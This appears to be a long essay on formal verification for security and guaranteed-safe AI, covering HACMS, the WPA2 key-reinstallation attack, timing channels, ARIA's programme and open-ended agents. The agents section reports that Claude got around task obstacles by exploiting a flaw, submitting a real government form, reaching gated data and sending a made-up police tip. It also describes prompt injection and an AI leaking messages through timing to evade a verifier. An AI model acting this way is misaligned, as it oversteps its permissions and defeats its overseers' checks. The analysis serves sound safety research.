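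The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote the flight software in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors, and used other tools to check a model of how the components fit together. They proved that the quadcopter is memory-safe, that it drops any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives.

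In the second phase each aircraft had a flight computer to keep it in the air and a mission computer for the radio and camera. The seL4 kernel divided the mission computer into two partitions, with the critical software in one and the camera software, running on ordinary Linux, in the other. A good deal remained unverified:

| Component | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
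| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, not verified |
| Flight-control code | All rewritten in Ivory | Partly rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera software and its Linux system | Not verified | Not verified |
| Tool that assembled the final software | Mostly not verified | Mostly not verified |

The engineers accepted VxWorks on the helicopter because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

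After the first phase, the Red Team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. After the second phase, it had six weeks to attack both aircraft and again could not break in remotely. The programme also gave it root access to the Linux partition, where it could then run any code. It destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA repeated this test on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and got the same result. As Fisher points out in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the attackers were also very well informed, since they had sat in on design meetings.

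The third phase added dishonest insiders and suppliers to the threat model. One attack came from a maintenance device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket, and another from a camera with preinstalled malware. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area, because a verified monitor overrode any attempt. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON, where visitors also failed to break it, as Gernot (2021) reported on seL4's mailing list.

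The proofs account for only part of the difference between before and after. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so ordinary encryption alone would have stopped some of the attacks. The test inside the Linux partition is better evidence for the proofs because the attackers faced the verified kernel directly. The Red Team's final report found no failure of isolation in any verified component. The attackers had six weeks and a hostile state might spend years, but the theorem gives a reason to expect the same result from a longer attempt.

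That reason depends on seL4's assumptions. DARPA describes the attackers as mathematically guaranteed to stay in the partition, but seL4's proofs assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The captured partition had low-level access to camera and WiFi hardware, and some devices of this kind can write to memory without going through the processor. Developers using seL4 must therefore verify the drivers of such devices.

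HACMS also did not consider commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail, as *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out. This omission follows from the programme's decision to accept every authorised command. That decision was reasonable for a military aircraft, but it makes the aircraft's safety depend on whoever holds the operator's credentials.

### How WPA2 failed after its proof

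The WPA2 protocol protected most WiFi networks in 2017. A laptop and a router start from a shared secret, usually based on the WiFi password, and exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches that this handshake was secure. Others had proved the encryption method secure, and for more than a decade the only serious attack was to guess the password. Then Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to read the traffic without learning the password or the key.

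WPA2 encrypts each packet $m$ by combining it with a stream of bits $S$, computed from the key $k$ and a packet number $n$:

$$c = m \oplus S(k, n)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that a bit of the result is 1 when the two input bits differ. If the laptop ever uses the same key and number for two packets, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions, and the stream cancels out:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

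Anyone who can guess the first packet, which may be a routine request, can work out the second. To prevent this, the laptop counts up from 0 and should never return to an earlier number while using the same key.

The attacker makes it go back. On receiving the third handshake message, the laptop installs the key, sets its counter to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation. The attacker sits between the two machines and blocks the confirmation. The router assumes that its own message got lost and sends it again. The attacker passes this copy on, and the laptop installs the same key a second time and resets its counter to 0. The packets that follow reuse the old numbers. (Some laptops reject the repeated message because it is unencrypted. Vanhoef and Piessens later got round this by abusing WPA2's sleep mode.)

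The theorem about the handshake was still true, because the attacker never learned the key. But its model ended once the two sides had agreed on a key, so it left out the step in which a laptop installs the key and sets a counter. The proof about the encryption started after that agreement and assumed that the counter's numbers never repeat. The standard list of attacker actions included blocking a message, but neither model covered an attacker who blocks a message to force a reinstallation and then reads traffic without the key.

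The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and they failed too. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own countermeasures and the one that the standards body IEEE had adopted. Cremers and colleagues then modelled WPA2, including key installation and sleep mode, and gave the attacker the new ability to exploit reused packet numbers. The model allows the 2017 attacks and the later variants when the repairs are left out, but Tamarin, a protocol verifier, proved that the keys stay secret once some of the later repairs are added.

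The work took about a person-year, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. Proof tools are good at working out everything an attacker could do with a known action, but a person has to think of the action first.

### Leaks through timing

seL4's developers left an action out of their model knowingly. Their confidentiality proof covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere that another can read it. The original paper, *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, states that the proof does not cover the fine-grained timing of the hardware.

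Suppose two programs, a Trojan and a Spy, share a processor but no memory. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. The Spy first fills the cache with its own data. The Trojan then sends a 1 by reading enough memory to push the Spy's data out, or a 0 by doing nothing. When the Spy runs again, it times its own reads, and slow reads mean 1. The Trojan can therefore pass a secret across the partition without either program touching the other's memory.

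Spectre, a family of attacks published in January 2018, can do this without a Trojan. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces of them in the cache. An attacker can induce wrong guesses in a non-malicious program so that it briefly reads a secret, and then recover the secret by timing cache accesses.

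This did not refute the seL4 theorem, whose assumptions had always excluded timing. seL4's list of assumptions even includes a warning that the hardware model leaves out some channels. That left seL4's users much better off than WPA2's, who had no warning. An organisation that read the list could have kept its most valuable secrets on a separate machine, but only if it understood how much "timing" covered.

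*Time Protection* (2018) calls isolation in memory solved but isolation in time unsolved. It proposes that the kernel divide the large caches among programs and wipe the small ones whenever it switches from one program to another. Wiping takes longer if the last program left more behind, so the kernel must also hide how long the wipe took. If the switch takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, for example, the kernel always waits until 40 have passed.

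Software alone can't close every timing channel. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that some were impossible to close in the original tests because the x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for wiping some of their internal state. A research processor based on RISC-V now has an instruction that wipes this state and waits for a fixed time.

The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks is not finished. In 2023 researchers defined what it means for a kernel to prevent such leaks, and *Proving the absence of microarchitectural timing channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) formalised the mechanisms in a way that could connect to seL4's existing proofs. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress and the one for its C code was further off. The team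 first planned to make the model record every memory address that the kernel touches. Many of the old proofs depended on nothing changing at points where the record now changed, and the team counted about 685 breakages beyond those it had already fixed. It has since switched to a less disruptive method.

More than eight years after Spectre, nobody has proved that seL4's code prevents timing leaks. A finished proof would still leave out other channels, such as variations in a processor's power use.

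### Does a more capable AI attacker weaken a proof?

Professional hackers failed to get out of the HACMS camera partition. The same proof would apply to an AI system far better at hacking than they were. It could write cleverer code and try much more of it, but all that code would still consist of the instructions and system calls in the proof's model, and the proof covers every combination of them.

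Capability does matter where a model treats something very difficult as impossible, as it does when it assumes perfect cryptography. An attacker who records a WPA2 handshake can test guesses at the password offline. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so a computer that tests a million a second needs at most 58 hours. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would still take about ten trillion years. Faster guessing therefore undermines the assumption if a person chose a short password, but not if the key is random. An attacker who found a mathematical weakness in the cipher could defeat random keys as well.

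A capable attacker can also discover actions that nobody has listed, and the proof may not protect against them. Finding the flaw in WPA2 meant noticing how two parts of a long standard interact. An AI system could read the whole standard and try thousands of odd combinations. The AI agent that attacked the lean-zip library worked in roughly this way and found no faults in the Lean code but two outside the proofs. An AI system might also impersonate an operator or talk one into giving a command, and HACMS treated all authorised commands as legitimate.

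Defenders can run the same search before attackers do, and when they find a new action, they can add it to the formal model and cover all its uses at once. But they can't tell when the search is complete, because next year's AI model might find an action that this year's best one missed. A message signed Gerwin on seL4's developer list makes the same point about undocumented processor state, which people can search for systematically but never know they have fully found.

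Proofs can still be useful against very capable attackers who go around them, because an unlisted action usually defeats some properties and leaves others standing. Spectre lets an attacker read secrets, but not change them. The seL4 project notes that its assumption about side channels applies only to the confidentiality proof, so timing leaks don't affect the proofs of integrity and functional correctness. An aircraft whose mission computer leaks information could therefore still be safe to fly.

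Guaranteed-safe AI must also treat the AI system itself as a possible attacker. The HACMS camera partition is an encouraging precedent, since it contained arbitrary hostile code. However, the AI's outputs include anything outsiders can observe. If a verifier checks the text of each answer but ignores how long it took, the AI can send unchecked messages through its delays, as the Trojan does.

### What makes a threat model last

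A threat model lasts longer if it doesn't depend on what attackers know. HACMS gave its attackers the source code, the design documents and root access to a partition, so a later leak of any of these would not have invalidated the results. Cofer and colleagues also drew security requirements from public catalogues of known attacks and weaknesses. These help designers but go out of date whenever somebody invents a new attack. Assuming that the attacker may run any code in the partition avoids this problem, provided that the hardware model is accurate.

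If a model excludes an action, something in the real world has to prevent it. A locked room keeps people away from a controller, and a machine with no radio can't receive wireless commands. No such barrier supported the assumption that nobody would think of blocking the fourth message. Sometimes designers can instead include the action in the model and specify how the system should respond. The HACMS engineers couldn't prevent jamming, so they required the aircraft to follow a set procedure when it lost its link.

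The choice of property matters too. Secrecy is fragile because almost any physical trace of a computation may reveal something, and it is hard to list every trace. To violate integrity, an attacker has to cause a change, and there are usually fewer ways to do that. Even so, researchers showed in 2014 that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack.

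Owners will sometimes have to extend a threat model, so it helps if they can do it easily. AI agents may soon repair most of the proofs that an extension breaks, but they can't add a missing instruction to processors already in use. A pump controller in a locked room, with one wired input and simple hardware, needs a threat model of only a few lines, which might hold for decades. A cloud server that keeps secrets while running strangers' code on a fast, partly undocumented processor will probably need a new threat model every few years.

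## Cyber defence

Proof can protect a hospital's remote-access gateway, which helps to protect the hospital, but nobody can state formally what it would mean for the whole hospital to be secure. The gateway accepts encrypted connections from the internet and passes some of them on. Engineers can list what may arrive at it, what may leave it and which connections it should allow. The hospital's security also depends on whether a receptionist believes a caller who claims to be from the IT department, whether the account of a surgeon who has left still works, and what the firm that services the scanners keeps on its laptops.

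Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £59 million programme on guaranteed-safe AI, makes a similar distinction. Its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concentrates on "pure cyber" attacks, which consist entirely of sending bits to code over a network or a bus. This excludes tricking people and exploiting misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. Drawing on two industry reports, ARIA attributes 30–40% of the cost of attacks to pure cyber. Perfect code would therefore leave most of the cost, and probably more than these figures suggest, because attackers who can't exploit the code will target staff instead.

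### Why proponents start here

ARIA originally planned to demonstrate its methods in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus.

One reason is that AI has made attackers stronger. ARIA's call mentions 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a 27-year-old flaw that a later model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues that such models help attackers and defenders about equally at finding bugs, but that defenders then have to deploy a fix despite maintenance schedules, old systems and uptime requirements. Attackers can use the bug in the meantime. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone finds one of them.

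Software can also be rebuilt and retested far more often than physical infrastructure such as a power grid. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target.

Urgency is a reason to try something, but it doesn't show that proof will work. Better evidence is that HACMS worked and that many of the properties defenders want are short to state. ARIA argues that the pure-cyber attack surface is bounded, so once code provably stays within its specification, an attacker has nothing left to find. This is true of the machine as modelled, but Spectre and Rowhammer exploited behaviour of real machines that the models left out. ARIA is paying for a red team because a specification, threat model or trusted base may have holes.

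### A firewall for infrastructure links

Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran many of their links over dedicated wires, and some of those links now cross the internet. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a formally verified firewall for such point-to-point links as his leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall decides which network traffic may pass. Dalrymple didn't give a design, but we can work out much of what the firewall's makers would have to prove.

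Suppose a control room sends commands to a pumping station, with a box at each end of the link. Let $C$ be the sequence of commands that the control room hands to its box, and $D$ the sequence that the other box delivers to the pumps. A first attempt at a specification is

$$D \sqsubseteq C$$

which means that $D$ is $C$ with some commands possibly missing. An attacker on the internet may block commands, since no software can prevent that, but can't forge, repeat or reorder them.

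The specification doesn't limit how long a command can be delayed. Suppose the control room sends "start pump" and an attacker holds the message back. The operators see nothing happen and send an engineer to look inside the pump. An hour later the attacker releases the message. The specification allows this because $D$ is still $C$ with nothing added. The designers need to add that the station discards any command more than, say, two seconds old. To check a command's age, the boxes need synchronized clocks or a fresh challenge for each command.

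The proof would then have to cover parsing, isolation and key handling. The station's box receives raw bytes from strangers and turns some of them into commands. If $p$ is the parser and $e$ the standard encoder, a good property is

$$p(b) = m \;\Rightarrow\; b = e(m)$$

so that the box accepts exactly one encoding of each command and rejects all other input. A looser parser might let through bytes that the firewall reads as "report status" and the pump reads as "stop".

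Isolation means that every route from the internet to the pumps goes through the checks. The designers could run the internet-facing code in one seL4 partition and the code that authenticates commands in another, much as HACMS separated the camera from the flight software. An attacker who took over the internet-facing partition could then cut the link but not issue commands.

The box must never reveal a key, must never reuse a packet number with the same key (the mistake behind the WPA2 attack), and must stop accepting a key when the operators revoke it. Programmers still make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's disclosure list (2026) includes two flaws that its models found in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. In one, the library reused numbers that should never repeat, and in the other, it failed to check whether somebody had altered a message.

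Much would still have to be assumed, including the strength of the cipher, the behaviour of the processor and the physical security of the equipment. ARIA's May call describes a system similar to the firewall, a verified control plane for WireGuard, a popular program for encrypted tunnels. The control plane decides which devices may reach which others and distributes their keys. Its proof would cover enrolment, key rotation and revocation, but would assume that the tunnel protocol and the service that issues identities work correctly.

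In another of ARIA's examples, a server for TLS, the web's encryption protocol, the builders can either assume that certificate checking works or verify it separately. They should verify it, because in 2026 Anthropic's models found a flaw in the wolfSSL library that would let an attacker forge certificates for any website, and one in the Botan library that would let an attacker bypass the certificate check completely.

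The firewall's makers would also have to assume that commands from the control room are legitimate. If an intruder takes over an operator's computer, the boxes will still deliver the intruder's commands promptly and in the right order. Putting the pump limiter inside the station's box would help, since the limiter rejects any setting above 995, regardless of who sends it.

A year after Dalrymple's interview, the firewall is still only a proposal, judging by ARIA's announcements. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports funding for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but doesn't mention a firewall. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says applicants in the autumn round would hear the result on 30 November, so another team may yet take up the firewall. The lack of a firewall project so far doesn't count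 against the idea, because the first projects were due to start only in September.

### A sandbox with a one-line specification

A sandbox is an enclosure for running programs that nobody trusts. A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* uses it to argue that specification is easy if you draw the boundary in the right place. Few people could specify Linux, or a hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine). But anyone can specify an inescapable sandbox: no program inside can write to a file outside. In symbols,

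$$\forall p \in \text{Inside}.\ \forall f \in \text{Outside}.\ \neg\,\mathrm{writes}(p, f)$$

Linux and the hypervisor then become internal parts. If either has a bug that matters, the proof fails. Nobody has to specify everything else they do.

The short specification also covers a flaw in Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor that Amazon uses to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. According to Anthropic's list, a program inside a virtual machine could change the size of a queue after the system had started using it, and so reach memory outside the virtual machine. The specification refers only to files, but a program that can overwrite the monitor's memory may be able to take control of the monitor and write any file it likes. Nobody could therefore complete the proof without dealing with the queue.

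The word "writes" makes the line less clear than it looks, though. Another flaw on the list was in runc, a tool that sets up containers, which are a lighter kind of sandbox. A misleading link in a container image could cause a write to the host's files. Runc itself, which is outside the sandbox, seems to have done the writing. If "writes" covers only what a program inside does directly, the theorem permits this attack. If it covers anything the program causes, the theorem also forbids a user from saving the program's results. The designers then have to list exceptions, such as one output folder, and the specification grows to perhaps a page, which is still much shorter than a specification of Linux.

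The line also permits programs inside the sandbox to read secrets and send them over the network, and a sandbox that ran nothing would satisfy it. The commenter concedes that the property is useless on its own and suggests a second one, that the modified system agrees with ordinary Linux on almost all inputs. The commenter also complains that nobody has released a full machine-readable model of any hardware in production use. Without one, the proof can rely only on a partial description of the processor.

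So the claim about boundaries is mostly right, but a short specification can still need an enormous proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that proof effort grows with the square of code size. Scaling up from seL4, $n$ lines would take

$$20 \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years}$$

without AI. For xv6 the formula gives almost nine person-years, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed about seven person-months, some fifteen times less. At their rate Firecracker, with 50,000 lines, would take about 33 person-years, and Linux, with 40 million, about 21 million. These numbers are shaky. The square law comes mainly from seL4, agents are improving quickly, and a proof of isolation needn't cover every function. Still, they favour building the sandbox on a small monitor over verifying whatever operating system happens to be there.

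### Old software and its unwritten requirements

Most of the software that needs defending already exists. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to have agents generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs. The requirements of such programs lie in decades of email chains, bug reports and folklore that no agent has seen, and the people who run a program may not know what it is meant to do either. COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government, is a particularly bad case because every vendor added its own extensions. Researchers who tried to define the language formally in the 1990s admitted that their work applied to only "40% of COBOL".

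Adam Chlipala replies that recovering old requirements won't matter much in the long run. He proposes that engineers regularly regenerate code using the best current methods, and widen the system they are redesigning until its outer specification becomes simple. For the nuclear plant, he suggests redesigning all of it around the goal of producing electricity safely. He worries that people in a hurry will put too much effort into "hardening rickety conventional code bases".

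The pessimists are right that replacing existing software with verified software is hard, because even a published standard is an unreliable guide to what programs really do. ARIA's call cites earlier work that found mature implementations of SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers, breaking parts of the SSH standard. Similarly, a twenty-year-old water meter might always have sent slightly malformed messages to a server that tolerated them. A verified server that followed the standard would reject those messages, and nobody would learn that it needed to accept them until the meter stopped reporting.

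The pessimists' point applies less to security properties. Proving that a program never writes outside its own memory, for example, doesn't require knowing what the program is for.

Chlipala is right where one owner controls the whole system and its purpose is simple. A cloud company could rebuild its storage service around the rule that customers get back what they stored. But widening the boundary of a hospital's record system doesn't simplify its specification, because the wider system includes more doctors, insurers and laws. Even "producing electricity safely" becomes a long specification once "safely" is defined. A new power plant also takes years to build, while attackers already have AI models.

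For the next few years it looks better to leave the old program alone and put a small verified component in front of it. ARIA asks for this kind of retrofit for critical infrastructure. The makers of the pumping station's firewall need to know which messages are legitimate, but they don't need to understand the station's software. They can learn most of the legitimate messages by recording traffic for a few months. The recording may well lack the emergency shutdown command, so somebody still has to ask the engineers about missing messages.

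### What memory safety would remove

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. That figure is probably too high for software in general. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have reported similar shares, but for their own products, which are written largely in C and C++. Anthropic's list had 95 public vulnerability records on 2 November 2026. About 70% of them were for memory errors, and most of the affected projects are written in C or C++.

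The remaining 30% includes four of the ten records rated critical, and these four have nothing to do with memory. Strangers could read the whole database of the publishing system Ghost, gain administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat, run their own code through the template tool Twig, or forge wolfSSL's certificates. To rule out flaws like the one in Rocket.Chat, a specification has to state who may do what, which differs from program to program.

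Memory safety is still the best bargain in the field, because its specification is the same for every program, and the Anthropic–Theorem library proofs suggest that agents can now prove it in bulk. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language gets most of the benefit without proofs. (Most, because Firecracker is written in Rust.)

Multiplying the 70% by ARIA's 30–40% suggests that perfect memory safety everywhere would remove roughly 21–28% of the cost of attacks, if that cost were spread evenly over vulnerabilities. The true figure could be much higher or lower, but perfect memory safety would probably still fall far short of solving cybercrime.

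### Attacks through people

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a November report in Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

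No proof about code stops somebody from attending a job interview. An exchange could instead assume that attackers will deceive some of its staff, and verify a component that limits the damage. Let $w_i$ be the withdrawals from the main reserve on day $i$. The component would enforce

$$w_i \le L \quad \text{for every day } i$$

whoever signs the request. With $L$ at $100 million, stealing $6.3 billion would take 63 days, and somebody would notice. The rule works only if nobody can raise $L$ quickly, including the chief executive, and then honest customers can't withdraw more than $L$ either when they all want their money on the same day. Deciding how much of that inconvenience to accept is the exchange's business, and no verifier can settle it.

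### Getting verified code installed

By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629, about one in eight, that the projects had patched. The share will rise, since some reports were only days old and some may be false alarms. But users still have to install the patches. When AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP that October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, since this was faster than making them safe.

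Much equipment is patched even more slowly. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* cites American rules on software updates for medical devices, fear of lawsuits, and the need for military hardware to work with other vendors' products. Some operators would rather tolerate continuous break-ins than the downtime for a patch.

A device that nobody can update for ten years ought to have correct software from the start, which is a reason to use proof. But the owners of such a device are also the least likely to replace its software with something new, however good the proof. Running the verified software on a separate box on the network cable avoids changing the certified device, but the box must be at least as dependable as the cable.

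Good verified software has often gone unused. Researchers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but programs written for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting to use it. Differences in coding style complicated Firefox's adoption of verified cryptographic code. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that in June 2025, eight years after the HACMS results appeared, Kathleen Fisher was still urging defence companies to adopt what she called "tried-and-true technology". DARPA offered them seed money to try it. AI agents can match an old library's interface and an organisation's coding style, which should remove some of these obstacles, but they can't shorten a regulator's review.

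### Good targets

The best targets are small, stand between strangers and something valuable, and have a job that fits on a page. They should also slot into an existing system without anyone having to rebuild it. Four of the examples in ARIA's call come close:

| Component | What a proof would establish | What stays assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Network-facing part of an SSH server | It handles any bytes as the standard prescribes or rejects them, and nobody gets a session without logging in | Cryptographic code, operating system |
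| WireGuard control plane | Only authorised devices can reach a given machine, even after a change of policy | Tunnel protocol, issuing of identities |
| Proof checker | It accepts only what follows from its axioms | Hardware, consistency of the logic |
| Output gate for an AI system | Every output passes through the required checks | Whether the checks are any good |

The SSH server is the strongest candidate because it has a published standard, is exposed to the whole internet and runs almost everywhere. The proof checker protects fewer people directly, but every other proof depends on it. The output gate is worth building, but its guarantee is only as useful as the filters behind it. Small virtual machine monitors, the pumping station's firewall and spending limits like the exchange's also belong on the list.

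Browsers and general-purpose operating systems are too large to verify in full, but their parsers and sandboxes are small enough. Spam filters and intrusion detectors are poor targets for verification at any size, because they have to distinguish a fraudulent invoice from a real one, or an intruder's login from that of an employee on holiday, and the bytes may be identical.

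## Open-ended agents and other open domains

An open-ended agent chooses its own steps to complete a task. For example, when an airline cancels a flight, a passenger might ask an agent to sort out the trip. The agent reads the airline's email, looks for another flight, fills in a refund form, writes to the hotel and pays a deposit, using websites whose workings nobody has described to it. Many people want a guarantee for this kind of AI more than for any other, but it meets none of the three conditions that successful proofs have shared.

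### The three conditions applied to an agent

The agent works in an open domain, even though its software may offer only four operations: fetch a page, click, type and send a message. Engineers can describe exactly what each operation does on the user's own computer, but the effects that matter happen elsewhere. A click may open a photograph on one site and cancel an insurance policy on another, and no interface lists what each click does.

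Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during tests and internal use, its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour consisted of Claude working around an obstacle when it could not finish a task as given. In one case, an unreleased model's practice copy of a government form failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form, which accepts the same clicks.

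Cutting the agent off from the internet would close the system, but only if the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, a January break-in that the company found in August. A proof that assumed isolation would have guaranteed nothing about those runs, and in the January case the false assumption would have gone unnoticed for seven months.

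The environment is no easier to model. If the agent emails the hotel to move the booking, the receptionist may agree, refuse, misread the dates or give the room to someone else. A sound over-approximation (a model that leaves out nothing that can happen) must allow for all of these and much stranger reactions, so hardly any email is provably safe. Leaving out the strange reactions makes the model usable but no longer sound. The reply may also come from another company's agent, which that company updated last night. Widespread use of the agent also changes its environment. After a storm, ten thousand copies may try to book the same forty seats.

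Anyone who writes text that the agent reads may be an adversary. A hotel review can include an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to forward the user's passport scan. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker's possible inputs are easy to specify, since they include any text at all. A decompression program similarly faces any sequence of bytes, and engineers can prove that it handles them all correctly. For the agent, they would have to prove that a huge neural network never obeys a malicious instruction, whatever its wording or context, and nobody knows how to do that. Some attacks don't need prompt injection. An email with the hotel's new bank details may come from the hotel or from a thief who has taken over its account, so even an honest, careful agent could pay the thief.

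### Nobody has a formula for harm

Even with a perfect model of the web and everyone on it, engineers would need a property to prove. An obvious candidate is that the agent leaves nobody worse off than if it had done nothing:

$$\forall i.\ u_i(\text{agent acts}) \ge u_i(\text{agent does nothing})$$

Here $u_i$ measures how well things go for person $i$. An agent that books the last seat on a flight breaks this rule, because another passenger then can't have it. The designers could exempt fair competition, but would have to define "fair", which legislators and courts still argue about. They would also have to decide who sets $u_i$ when people disagree about what is good for them.

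Developers can instead list forbidden actions, but such lists have gaps. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip from someone who claimed to remember seeing a person near the scene. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, and the police system marked the tip as spam. A verifier that used those instructions as its specification would not have flagged the submission.

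Conversation is even harder to verify. An essay on evaluating models, *toward a public science of model behavior*, gives the example of a vulnerable user who wants to talk about mental health. Defining a good reply is difficult, and reliably judging whether a particular reply meets the definition is even more difficult. A verifier can't check a reply without both a definition and an agreed way to apply it.

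Even strong advocates of proof leave this problem for later. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI should run only with a machine-checked proof that it meets human requirements. But they set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with ones that are easy to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

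### The critics' arguments

Andrew Dickson, who argued from the Mars lander that proofs about software don't extend to the physical world, also has a more general argument against guarantees for AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the main steps, which go roughly like this:

1. A proof is about a formal model, so it guarantees only what happens in the model.
2. The gravest AI threats, such as engineered viruses and loss of control, work through bodies, minds and societies, so the model would have to include them.
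3. Applying such a model takes detailed data about the starting state of the world, as well as the right rules.
4. AI helps mainly with finding proofs, while the hard part is modelling and specification. An AI capable of doing that part would arrive too late.

Dickson concludes that we shouldn't expect strong guarantees against these threats in the near term.

Nobody disputes the first step. The third is too strong as a general claim, as the water tank example showed. But nobody can limit the receptionist's behaviour the way engineers limit the tank's inflow, because no measurement taken today restricts what a person might do tomorrow.

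The fourth step has held up only in part. AI systems now write proofs that would have taken experts years, so the proponents were right on that point. But the agents that verified the xv6 kernel still needed two researchers to tell them what to prove, which is the division of labour Dickson expected. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which is plainly true of an agent that deals with strangers all day.

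Similar doubts predate the guaranteed-safe AI proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. A proof about an agent that books flights could lose its relevance much sooner, when a website is redesigned. The paper also contains a better objection, that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable and unknown environments.

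In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers doesn't help either, because the actual network rounds its numbers.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposes replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct. He describes training a small network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the method the network had learned and rewrote it as a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But addition has an exact, well-known specification, and nobody could write one for "sorts out a cancelled trip sensibly". Hatfield-Dodds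 also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some tasks would still need a network, and somebody would have to deal with its risks.

The design by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require verifying the AI's parameters, since its verifier can check what the AI proposes instead of how the AI works. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

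Moving the problem from the AI to the world model is worthwhile if the world is easier to model than the AI. This is true of the tank, because water and valves are far simpler than the network that decides when to run the pumps. The travel agent's world model would be harder, because it would have to cover airlines, thieves, receptionists and other companies' networks, each at least as hard to describe as the agent. The objection is therefore right about open-ended agents, but it is a poor reason to give up on safety guarantees for systems like the tank.

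### What Ammann concedes and what she maintains

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach looks unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. She also calls it less suited to problems that chaotic dynamics dominate or that depend on what individual people do. It works better where individual differences average out. For example, an electricity company can predict the demand of a million households fairly well, even though it can't predict when one of them will boil a kettle.

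A personal agent presents both of the difficulties that people introduce, because it works in natural language and its results depend on particular people. Ammann and her critics therefore disagree less about such agents than about power grids and supply chains, where she expects guaranteed-safe AI to work.

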